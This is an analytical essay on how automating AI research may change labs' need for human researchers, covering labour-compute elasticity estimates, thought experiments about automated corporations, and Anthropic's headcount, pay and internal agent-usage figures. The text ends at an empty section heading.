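The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a lab can replace workers with compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is the percentage by which the lab would raise its compute per worker to produce the same research at the lowest cost. At an elasticity of zero, the lab needs workers and compute in fixed proportions, so the ratio stays the same. Economists call two inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

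A standard formula for research output R is:

R = (0.5·L^ρ + 0.5·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the sum of human and agent labour, C is compute for experiments, and the elasticity is 1/(1−ρ). When the elasticity is 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes R = √(L × C).

A lab starts with L and C both at 1, so R is 1 and each extra unit of labour is worth 0.5. Agents then raise L to 100 while C stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and R = 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5) = 1.98. The last column gives the number of extra ordinary workers who would add as much as making every experiment 1% more informative, assuming the lab began with 1,000 researchers.

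| Elasticity | Research output | Value of one more unit of labour | Ordinary workers equal to 1% better experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.0002 | 10 million |
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.28 | 100 |

An extra worker is worth less than before in all three cases, even when research goes 30 times as fast. At an elasticity of 0.5, the value falls by a factor of about 2,500 because output cannot exceed 2, however many agents the lab runs. These figures apply to a hire whose work an agent could also do, since people and agents are interchangeable in the formula.

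Researchers with unusually good taste design better experiments. In the formula, better experiments have the same effect as more compute, so they are most valuable when compute is the bottleneck. A lab in that position might reject nearly all ordinary applicants and still offer a few star researchers enormous pay.

The example slightly overstates the benefit of agents because, unlike human researchers, they need chips to think. If the lab diverts a fifth of its experiment compute to running them, output falls from 1.98 to 1.59 at an elasticity of 0.5 but barely changes at an elasticity of 2.

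People can also be the bottleneck if agents do only some of the tasks, as in METR's formula. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the same kind of shortage. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments, but notes that this compute could also limit progress. The distinction matters a great deal for staffing, because a lab should hire if it is short of people but mostly shouldn't if it is short of chips.

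### Estimates from the labs' own data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure this elasticity at frontier labs. It examined how the labs' compute per employee changed with wages and compute prices. The data run to 2024 and start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese lab DeepSeek. There are only 27 observations, each for one lab in one year.

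Much of the data is rough. The headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and don't separate researchers from other staff. Wages for some years come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts, and Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from sources such as job postings and salary websites. Their only source on research compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year.

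They then estimated the elasticity in two ways. In the compute version, C is the amount of research compute, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58. In the frontier-experiment version, C is the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

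If the formula gives labour and compute equal weights and compute is held fixed, 100 times the labour produces about 35 times the research at an elasticity of 2.58, but no extra research at an elasticity of zero.

The versions conflict because compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. Suppose wages double, the price of a calculation halves, and a frontier experiment needs 100 times as many calculations as before. Relative to wages, a calculation now costs a quarter of what it did, but a frontier experiment costs 25 times as much. Suppose the lab also shifts its spending from pay to compute over the same period. If C is compute, the lab has bought far more of something that became cheaper, as one would expect if compute can substitute for researchers. If C is experiments, the lab has kept paying for something that became more expensive, which suggests that its researchers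 can't do without them.

It isn't clear which version is right. If the compute version were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, but it moves the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10. But the frontier-experiment version has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu always set research compute at a third of training compute, so in their data every lab can run the same number of frontier experiments every year. They concede that the estimate from this version could be badly wrong.

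They also repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Change | Compute version | Frontier-experiment version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the other values in its column are above 1. At 0.89, 100 times the labour gives only about 7 times the research. So even the optimistic version depends a good deal on how one calculates the price of a chip.

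The past may also be a poor guide because compute per employee kept rising in these years, whereas a lab full of AI agents would have far less compute per worker. Because the estimates treat all labour as equally good, they can't show how much a lab would lose if its best researchers left.

The elasticity also affects the takeoff models. In the law of motion, progress accelerates after full automation if λ, the return to extra research effort, is larger than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that with a fixed amount of research compute, this test is valid only if the elasticity is above 1. At exactly 1, λ must be more than twice β if labour and compute have equal weight. Below 1, β must be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as methods improve. A constant human staff could then set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu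 consider fairly implausible.

### Slow, normal and automated corporations

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and his coauthor Lifland try to make progress on the same question without data. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), they ask readers to imagine three companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
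| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier lab | Like today's labs after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp stands for a frontier lab in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same lab after it has replaced its researchers with 200,000 AIs that work 50 times as fast as people. Each AI does 50 years of work in a calendar year, so the lab's 10 million chips supply only a fiftieth as much compute per year of work. The table therefore lists them as 200,000 chips.

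Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he argues that it should speed up research at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would be only slightly faster, has to explain why today's labs happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping.

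The elasticity can provide such an explanation. SlowCorp has 16 researcher-years of labour, NormalCorp 4,000 and AutomatedCorp 10 million. If NormalCorp's labour and compute both count as 1, and differences in quality and duplicated work don't matter, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity | SlowCorp's progress | AutomatedCorp's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/125 of NormalCorp's | 2 times NormalCorp's |
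| 1 | 1/16 | 50 times |
| 2 | 1/3.5 | 650 times |

The two steps are comparable only when the elasticity is close to 1. At 0.5, it is consistent to think that SlowCorp would be crippled and that AutomatedCorp would gain little.

Greenblatt illustrates this objection with a wheat field, where a farmer with a hundredth of the water harvests much less, but a hundred times the water hardly helps. A lab that has balanced its spending on pay and chips might be in the same position. He doubts this matters much, because research compute grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years or so before 2025 without either input becoming useless. Labs also can't hire people who are much faster or much better at any price, so he sees no reason to think today's balance is special.

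In the LessWrong discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader answered that the number of experiments near the frontier had not grown in this way. Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on the same point. Greenblatt replied that a lab could aim for smaller models and run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that the lab might give up a factor of 1,000 in training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The reader thought this plausible, but doubted that researchers could have invented tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, because models that small may have been too weak to learn either.

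Both have a point. Labs still use some methods that researchers found with far less compute, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But another reader pointed out that many ideas look good in small experiments and then fail or even make the model worse at full size. The value of extra labour depends on how often this happens, which a lab could measure from its own records.

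Another objection is that SlowCorp is an unfair comparison. It has 625,000 chips per researcher, far more than today's methods are designed for. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated much more of its testing, and would probably do much better than a present-day lab suddenly placed in the same position. SlowCorp's failure would then be partly a failure to adapt, whereas AutomatedCorp would have 50 years to do so. This weakens the case for a tenfold gain, although the reader who raised the objection did not know how large the correction should be.

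Extra workers may also duplicate each other's work. One reader imagined 1,000 AI groups that find the same 20 insights 50 times. Greenblatt had already allowed for some of this by assuming that AutomatedCorp's 50-fold increase in workers speeds up progress only as much as SlowCorp's fivefold cut slows it, by a factor of about three. Most of his speed-up therefore has to come from faster and better researchers. Scott Alexander, one of AI 2027's authors, argues similarly in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that even if more researchers don't help, the same researchers thinking faster must help somewhat. He also describes the sceptics' answer that AIs may have to be smarter than human researchers before they use compute much more efficiently. In that case, AIs that only matched human researchers would not speed up research much, and good human judgment would keep its value for longer.

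One drawback of the thought experiment for forecasting staffing is that SlowCorp loses time, people and all its above-median researchers at once, so a guess about its progress doesn't show which loss matters most. NormalCorp has a core of about 300 experienced people, and most of the others are more like typical tech employees. It would be more useful to compare a NormalCorp without those 300 to one without the other 3,700.

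Based on AutomatedCorp's numbers, if all 4,000 people stayed and worked alongside the AIs for the year, they would supply 0.04% of the labour, even if they were as good as the AIs. Losing them would slow research by less than 0.04% at any elasticity. They could still matter, but only for work that the AIs can't do or that the company won't let the AIs do.

### What a lab spends on chips and on people

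Anthropic spent nearly four times as much on compute and infrastructure as on staff in the first nine months of 2026, based on costs it had to publish because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure spending rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in that period, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) gives $4.8 billion for personnel in the same nine months, including bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and stock. In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than half of its operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

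That ratio exaggerates the difference for research, because much of the compute serves customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Personnel cost about $3.1 billion in those six months, but that figure includes staff outside research, such as lawyers.

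The pay figures are also too low. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports that Anthropic hadn't yet counted the cost of one kind of employee stock, because the awards depend on the share sale. If the sale had taken place on June 30, Anthropic would have recorded another $2.9 billion immediately. Some of that belongs to earlier periods, but adding all of it would bring personnel costs for the half-year to about $6 billion, roughly the same as research and training compute. A further $23.7 billion would be recorded over the following years, so pay may look much more significant relative to compute after the sale than it does now.

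If half of Anthropic's personnel costs were for research staff (a share chosen for illustration), people would account for between a fifth and a third of its combined spending on research pay and compute. A lab that divides its budget efficiently would then get about 0.2% to 0.3% more research from 1% more researchers. The real figure may be lower, because an extra chip may be worth more to Anthropic than it costs. Tom's Hardware reports that the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that customers want more compute than it has.

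The trend in spending doesn't show what the elasticity is. Personnel costs in the third quarter of 2026 were 3.5 times those of a year earlier, while compute costs over the first nine months were 4.3 times those of the same months of 2025. Both of Whitfill and Wu's versions start from a shift towards compute, but they lead to opposite conclusions.

Spending on labour is also getting harder to distinguish from spending on compute. When Anthropic uses chips to run Claude as a researcher, it records the cost as compute, although those chips supply labour in the formula. If agents do more of the research each year, wages will cover a shrinking share of the labour the company pays for.

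## Headcount and pay at the labs since 2023

A lab's staff costs can fall relative to its compute costs while its headcount grows, as has happened at Anthropic. The company had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to perhaps 4,500 in early 2026. Both are now larger than the company of about 3,000 employees that AI 2027 compares with OpenBrain.

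### The counts and their sources

The most reliable numbers come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in a filing like this, so Anthropic had good reason to count carefully. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cites the filing's headcounts of about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. The article also reports growth of about 170% over the last year, which implies about 1,960 employees in September 2025.

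The counts for 2023 come from The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. The evidence for OpenAI's count of 4,500 is much weaker. It comes from a chart by the software site SaaStr, which Sci-Tech Today reproduced next to an annual revenue figure of $24 billion. OpenAI reported revenue at that rate in March 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026), so the count probably dates from about then.

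| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | 375 (February) | The Information |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 | The Information |
| End of 2024 | 940 | – | Anthropic's filing |
| September 2025 | 1,960 | – | Calculated from the filing |
| Early 2026 | – | 4,500 | SaaStr, via Sci-Tech Today |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | – | Anthropic's filing |

A better figure for OpenAI may take a while, because the company filed its own registration statement confidentially. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports that chief executive Sam Altman has ruled out a share sale before 2027, and that OpenAI does not have to publish the document until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

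Staff at Google DeepMind, Meta's AI group and xAI are harder to count because these labs belong to larger companies, whose published headcounts cover all employees. Meta has about 67,000 employees, most of whom don't do AI research. DeepSeek is private and has no share offering that would require it to publish a headcount.

Anthropic's headcount grew 3.5-fold in 2023 and 3.1-fold in 2024, and has grown about 2.7-fold a year since then. In the last of those years the company added about 3,300 people, more than it had employed at the start of that year. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that by September 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of the contributions to the company's code. If automation has reduced Anthropic's need for staff, the effect is not yet large enough to show in total headcount.

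This growth also makes the takeoff models harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues cited estimates that headcount at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year until 2024, and Anthropic's growth rate has stayed within that range. Its research staff has probably grown along with its use of agents, so faster progress could come from either.

### Counting people by their online profiles

Many published headcounts come from firms such as Revelio Labs, which work from online professional profiles. Roughly speaking, they count the people who name a company as their current employer, then adjust for those who have no profile or are slow to update it. This method works even for companies that publish no staffing figures, and it gives a breakdown by job and country. But it can overcount by including contractors, people on short fellowships, former employees with outdated profiles and people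 who falsely claim to work there, and it can undercount by missing employees who keep their employer private.

Sci-Tech Today reproduces a series for Anthropic that it attributes to Revelio. It doesn't match the other figures:

| Date | The Information or Anthropic's filing | Revelio series | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 300 | 701 | 401 |
| End of 2024 | 940 | 1,314 | 374 |
| September 2025 | 1,960 | 2,403 | 443 |

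The difference stays at around 400 while the company grows more than sixfold. If Revelio overcounted by a fixed percentage, the difference would have grown too. A constant difference looks more like a fixed group of profiles that don't belong to employees, although three dates provide only limited evidence.

The regional breakdown for 2026 suggests where some of them might be. It lists 121 people in Sub-Saharan Africa but only 75 in Western Europe, which seems odd for a company that had announced plans to hire in Zurich. Africa, South and Southeast Asia, South America and the Arab States together account for 446. Some of these people surely work for Anthropic, particularly in South Asia, but others might be contractors or might have falsely claimed to work there.

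The surplus makes early growth look too slow. The Revelio series shows an increase of 87% during 2024, when Anthropic's staff more than tripled. Later figures are closer to the filing. The series reaches 3,830 in the first quarter of 2026, or about 3,400 without the surplus, compared with about 3,200 if staff grew steadily between the dates in Anthropic's filing. The series is therefore reliable for the direction of growth and roughly for the recent level, but not for how fast Anthropic grew when it was small.

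Errors like this could affect research that relies on such databases, including Whitfill and Wu's, which used PitchBook's headcounts. If PitchBook had the same surplus as Revelio, its count of Anthropic's staff would be more than double the true figure in 2023 but only 40% too high in 2024, and the calculated change in compute per employee would be badly wrong.

Sci-Tech Today mistakenly gives Anthropic's growth in the year to early 2026 as 13.4% and concludes that hiring is slowing. But its own table shows the workforce rising from 1,573 to 3,830, an increase of 143%, and the number of people added per quarter more than tripling. Anyone who read only the percentages might think that AI agents had nearly ended hiring at Anthropic.

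### What the new employees do

A growing total doesn't show that a lab still needs researchers, since it could be hiring salespeople. The data firm Crustdata, also cited by Sci-Tech Today, counted 1,948 hires at Anthropic from January to July 2026. That total is plausible, because steady growth between the dates in the filing would have added about 2,000 people in those months. The categories below combine some of Crustdata's:

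| Work | Hires |
|---|---|
| Technical staff, software engineering, research and fellows | 733 |
| Sales, marketing, partnerships and applied AI | 609 |
| Finance, operations, administration and recruiting | 287 |
| Policy, legal and safeguards | 89 |
| Not listed | 230 |

Technical hiring didn't stop. In seven months Anthropic hired more than three-quarters as many technical people as its total headcount at the end of 2024. But the number of them who do research could be anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred. Only 63 are listed under "research and fellows", while 623 are "technical staff", a title that AI labs give to both researchers and engineers, including engineers who build products.

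Outsiders could also easily miss the switch from junior engineers to research scientists that Toner and colleagues suggest watching for, because both groups share a job title.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee has been at Anthropic for roughly nine months. This is not evidence of high turnover, because if a company grows 2.7-fold a year, half of its staff will have joined in the last eight months or so even if nobody ever leaves.

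By the same calculation, at least half of the people who worked at Anthropic in September 2026 had joined since about mid-January. Axios reported in January that AI was already doing 90% of the programming for the company's products, so these employees have never worked there when people wrote most of the product code. The company must have wanted them for something else, such as directing agents, checking their work or selling the results.

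Anthropic also seems to have planned further growth. Sci-Tech Today reports that it had 74 open positions in 2023, 135 in 2024, 654 in 2025 and 1,095 in 2026. Companies sometimes leave an advertisement up after filling the job, or use one advertisement to hire several people, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how many people Anthropic planned to hire.

### Customers, money and rivals

Customer demand is an obvious reason for Anthropic's hiring. Its revenue rose by about 1,200% in the year to September 2026, far more than its headcount. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. At $1.4 million per employee, Anthropic would have needed about 25,000 people to bring in the same revenue.

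Anthropic attributes part of this gain to Claude. According to Rai, it told investors that employees in research, engineering, sales and operations can use several agents for work that would traditionally take a larger team. If so, automation has held back hiring even though headcount rose. But 25,000 is a poor estimate of how many people Anthropic would have hired without Claude. When an existing customer doubles its use of a model, the company needs more chips but hardly any more staff, so revenue per employee could have risen steeply even without agents.

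Some of the growth comes from expansion abroad, which forecasts of research automation do little to predict. In September 2025 Anthropic said it would triple its staff outside the United States and expand its applied AI team fivefold that year, citing demand from customers abroad, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). It planned more than 100 jobs in Dublin, London and Zurich, and its first Asian office, in Tokyo.

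Labs also hire because they have the money. In 2023, when agents could do very little research, the language-model company Cohere grew from 150 people to 275 and the video company Synthesia from 139 to 300, according to The Information. Both had raised far less than Anthropic. By June 2026 Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would cover its personnel costs for about 20 years at the rate of early 2026, so it is under no financial pressure to find out which employees it could do without.

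On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI improve itself, and the company claims that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Hiring 3,300 people in a year is consistent with that plan, because a lab that expects agents to take over research in three years still has to compete until then, and losing its position would cost it far more than a few thousand salaries.

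### Cuts

Some labs have also cut jobs. In October 2025 Meta eliminated about 600 positions in its AI group. Alexandr Wang, who leads the group, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would have more responsibility. Meta spared the new team it had built around researchers recruited from rival labs. A month earlier xAI had dismissed about 500 of the people who label and write training data for its models, and said it would hire many more specialists for the same kind of work.

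Neither company said that agents had taken over the jobs, but both cuts resemble what some forecasts imply. Meta kept a small group of highly paid researchers and let others go, as a lab might if it had too little compute to keep everyone usefully busy. xAI moved from generalists to experts, which fits Autor and Thompson's account of what happens when automation removes the simpler parts of an occupation. But Meta had merged several teams with overlapping work, and companies often dismiss people after a reorganization even when AI plays no part.

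The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI closed or delayed several projects in early 2026 to concentrate on its coding agent. A growing company can usually find other work for the people on a closed project, so closures don't necessarily lead to layoffs.

Departures from Anthropic may soon become hard to interpret too. The company's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. IBTimes UK reports that outstanding stock options were worth $98 billion at the end of June, and that holders could already exercise about half of them. Certain eligible staff may sell or transfer 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its annual results. Some of these people will have enough money to retire. If Anthropic's research staff shrinks in 2027, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Claude had taken over research work or newly rich employees had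 left.

### What the average employee costs

Anthropic's personnel costs rose from $489 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar. That is about $107,000 per month for each of its 5,300 employees. Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* explains that this isn't a salary, because nearly two-thirds of it is the accounting cost of stock. Without the stock, the average is about $460,000 a year.

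Anthropic's personnel costs rose 3.5-fold in a year, mostly because headcount rose 2.7-fold. The cost per person rose by about 30%, and much of that may reflect how the company accounts for its stock. Personnel costs fell from more than twice Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 15% of revenue by 2026.

Rai reports that in April 2026 the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, first exceeded the company's monthly personnel costs excluding stock. Running the model costs Anthropic less than those prices. But customers want more compute than the company has, so using Claude internally means giving up some sales, which makes the customer price a fair measure of what the agents cost. Anthropic still kept hiring, so it apparently doesn't see agents as a complete replacement for the people it could hire with the same money.

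### The price of a star researcher

Averages hide the very large offers that a few researchers receive. In 2025 Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's best people signing bonuses of up to $100 million. OpenAI later announced a bonus of $1.5 million to retain its own staff, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*. Altman was not a neutral source on a rival's offers, and "up to" could describe a single case. But other sources confirm the competition for qualified staff. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that this competition had become considerably more intense, and the Los Angeles Times wrote in June 2026 of top researchers who demand multimillion-dollar offers.

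A $100 million bonus can make sense if a researcher's taste helps a lab make better use of expensive compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spends about $12 billion a year on compute for research and training. Someone who made that compute 1% more valuable would be worth about $120 million a year. Few people influence a whole lab, but a researcher whose team uses 2% of the compute would add the same value by making the team's experiments 50% more valuable. That is a large improvement, but not an absurd one if Kokotajlo and Lifland's friends were even roughly right about how much the best researchers differ from the median.

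The company may also be paying for benefits that don't depend on the recruit having better taste than the people already there. A recruit from a rival lab knows which ideas that lab has tried and which of them failed, which could save months of experiments. The rival also loses a researcher, and other good researchers may follow the recruit to the company.

High pay also doesn't imply that taste will stay valuable for long, since an offer made in 2025 mainly shows that taste was scarce that year. If Meta's managers expected AI to match the best researchers within two years, they might pay even more until then, because a lead at that point could be decisive. In AI 2027, the best researchers work around the clock in June 2027 for much the same reason.

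The length of a pay commitment would be better evidence than its size of how long a lab expects to need its researchers. In June 2026 Anthropic expected to spread the remaining cost of its restricted stock over an average of about 2.1 years, so it was prepared to reward many of its current staff into 2028. But employees generally have to stay to receive such stock, and a company can dismiss them before then if it no longer needs them. A lab that was confident of needing its researchers for longer could guarantee their pay for five years, whether or not it still had work for them. Researchers would have reason to worry if the best offers started to consist mostly of cash for the next 12 months.

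## What employees do when agents do most of the hours

Anthropic's growth shows that the company still wants employees, but it doesn't show what work it wants them to do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They used the company's employment data, logs of agent use, calendars, internal messages, staff surveys, measures of output and interviewers' scorecards for job applicants, and they interviewed 17 employees.

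Outsiders can't check these records. Anthropic published the study on October 16, 2026, ten days before it filed to sell shares, and the company benefits if its agents look productive. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes that two of the four researchers are Anthropic economists. The other two are Wilmers, a professor at MIT, and Catipon, a data scientist at the software company Atlassian. The researchers caution that other employers couldn't copy many of Anthropic's practices.

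### Fewer juniors in a growing company

Junior employees made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 but 9% in 2026. Their share of the whole technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a detailed Chinese account of the study, stresses that total and technical employment both kept growing.

The number of junior employees probably grew too. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the start of 2025 and, if it grew steadily between the dates in its filing, about 4,100 in mid-2026. If technical staff made up about 60% of the company at first and 56% later, the number of junior technical employees rose from roughly 120 to 320.

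Anthropic's hiring of junior technical people may have barely changed. The company grew at the same rate in both periods, adding about 80 people a month in early 2025 and 350 a month in mid-2026. If 60% of the earlier hires and half of the later ones were technical, its junior technical hires rose only from about 13 a month to 16, while its more experienced technical hires more than quadrupled. These estimates are rough, and junior hiring may have fallen since, because job postings for juniors have dropped sharply since December 2025.

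Around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said in an April 2026 survey that they were hiring less because of AI, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Technical hiring still grew, so these managers were presumably comparing their hiring with what it would have been without AI. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI replaced some hiring, but it depends on how well managers can guess how many people they would otherwise have hired.

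Anthropic could also have turned to experienced applicants because it had become rich and famous enough to attract them. Comparing it with similar companies that use less AI would help separate the two explanations, but the study covers only Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Can AI replace junior workers?* describes a broader study by two Harvard doctoral students, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger. They compared 10,600 companies that had advertised for people to build AI into their operations with 274,000 that hadn't. Over six quarters, junior roles declined 7.7% more at the first group, mainly because those companies recruited more slowly, while senior hiring showed no such gap. Anthropic's change is in the same direction but much larger.

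The technical share of Anthropic's staff also fell from 61% to 56% within a year. Together with the headcounts for September 2025 and September 2026, these shares imply that the technical staff grew about 2.5-fold and the rest of the staff threefold. Financial Express reports that the share fell partly because non-technical employees now build software for themselves. One sales representative made a dashboard and a sales pipeline in three to four hours. Non-technical employees' coding sessions with agents rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026 (presumably an average per person). But Anthropic is also opening offices abroad, which requires many salespeople and would have lowered the technical share anyway.

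### What an agent hour is worth

By August 2026, Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. An agent hour isn't equivalent to a human hour, because an agent might do a person's full day of work in an hour or spend the hour building on a mistake it made in the first minute.

Agent hours first exceeded human hours in March, counting both agents that employees direct and agents that run on their own. According to 华尔街见闻, the six-to-one figure for August includes only the directed agents, so a ratio for all agents would be higher.

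In August, directed agents in Anthropic's research organizations worked 19 hours for every human hour. For a 40-hour week, that is 760 agent hours per employee, which four or five agents could supply by running day and night. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has 67 copies of Agent-3 per employee in March 2027. Counting Anthropic's self-directed agents as well would narrow the gap, but the August ratio doesn't show by how much.

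Output per employee is a better guide to what the agents add. Financial Express gives these increases between December 2025 and May 2026:

| Output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer | 5.1-fold |
| Data queries per data scientist | 3.1-fold |
| Contracts per legal employee | 3.1-fold |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7-fold |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4-fold |
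| Invoices per accounts payable employee | 1.4-fold |

The gains are smaller where the work depends on people outside the company, such as customers and job applicants. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that Anthropic still wants people to handle sales calls and interviews. Employees can spend the time they save on this work. One told the researchers that automation left time for 30% more client meetings.

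More commits could come from a busier company rather than from agents. To check this, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't during the same period. Their method adjusts for lasting differences between engineers and for changes that affect everyone in a given month. For example, if an adopter goes from 20 commits a month to 50 while a non-adopter goes from 20 to 25, they would attribute 25 of the adopter's 30 extra commits to the agent. They found that commits rose sharply after adoption.

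Agents may not have caused the whole increase. Some engineers may have adopted an agent because they were starting a large project, in which case their commits would have risen anyway. The gap between the groups would also overstate the company's gain if the adopters produced so much code that the other 74 had to spend their days reviewing it.

Extra commits may also be less valuable than earlier ones. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. This work included small fixes and "nice-to-have" tools, which people might reasonably have skipped when they had to write the code themselves.

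Wilmers and colleagues also compared the quality of agent-written and hand-written code by measuring how much of each the company deleted or reversed within 90 days. They compared code from the same employee, in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and the agents' code fared about as well. But someone usually has to notice a flaw before removing it, so if engineers read less of the agents' code, bad code could survive past 90 days and pass this test.

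### Why attention runs out

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the main limit on what agents produce. An agent can write code much faster than a person can, but people still need as much time as before to read the code and decide whether it is good.

Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's attention. Someone who does nothing else can answer 12 requests an hour, which keeps six agents busy. If that person starts 24 more agents, output stays the same. On average six agents are working and 24 are waiting, so the agents spend 80% of their time waiting.

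Anthropic's figures have the same proportions. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* describes the six agent hours per employee hour as "active work hours", which suggests that they exclude the waiting. If they include it, agents worked for only 1.2 hours per employee hour. Employees probably get more than 30 minutes of agent work for five minutes of attention, because they also have other things to do.

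Faster agents wouldn't raise output in this example. If an agent did the same work in 15 minutes, the person would still answer 12 requests an hour, and only the ratio of agent hours to human hours would change, falling from six to three. Output would rise if each answer started a larger piece of work, if answering took less time, or if a second person helped. Agents have been doing more work per answer. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, Claude took about 20 actions before it needed human input, whereas six months earlier it took about ten.

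Reading everything would take more time than most employees have:

| Employees | Hours needed to read a week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Sales | 35 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

These estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, according to Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026). He adds that a week has only 168 hours, so engineers couldn't read all the agents' output even if they never slept. They don't need to, since much of it is presumably intermediate steps that nobody will use. But an engineer who reads for ten hours a week sees about 2% of the output, and has to choose that 2% without knowing what is in the rest.

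Hochstein also points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Anthropic pays employees even when they are idle, but a waiting agent uses hardly any compute, and its chips can do other work. Waiting is a loss only if the work the agent would have done next is valuable. Many agents in a research team would use a quicker answer to start another experiment, but if the team is short of chips, they would then have to wait for chips instead.

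### Managing agents and talking to people

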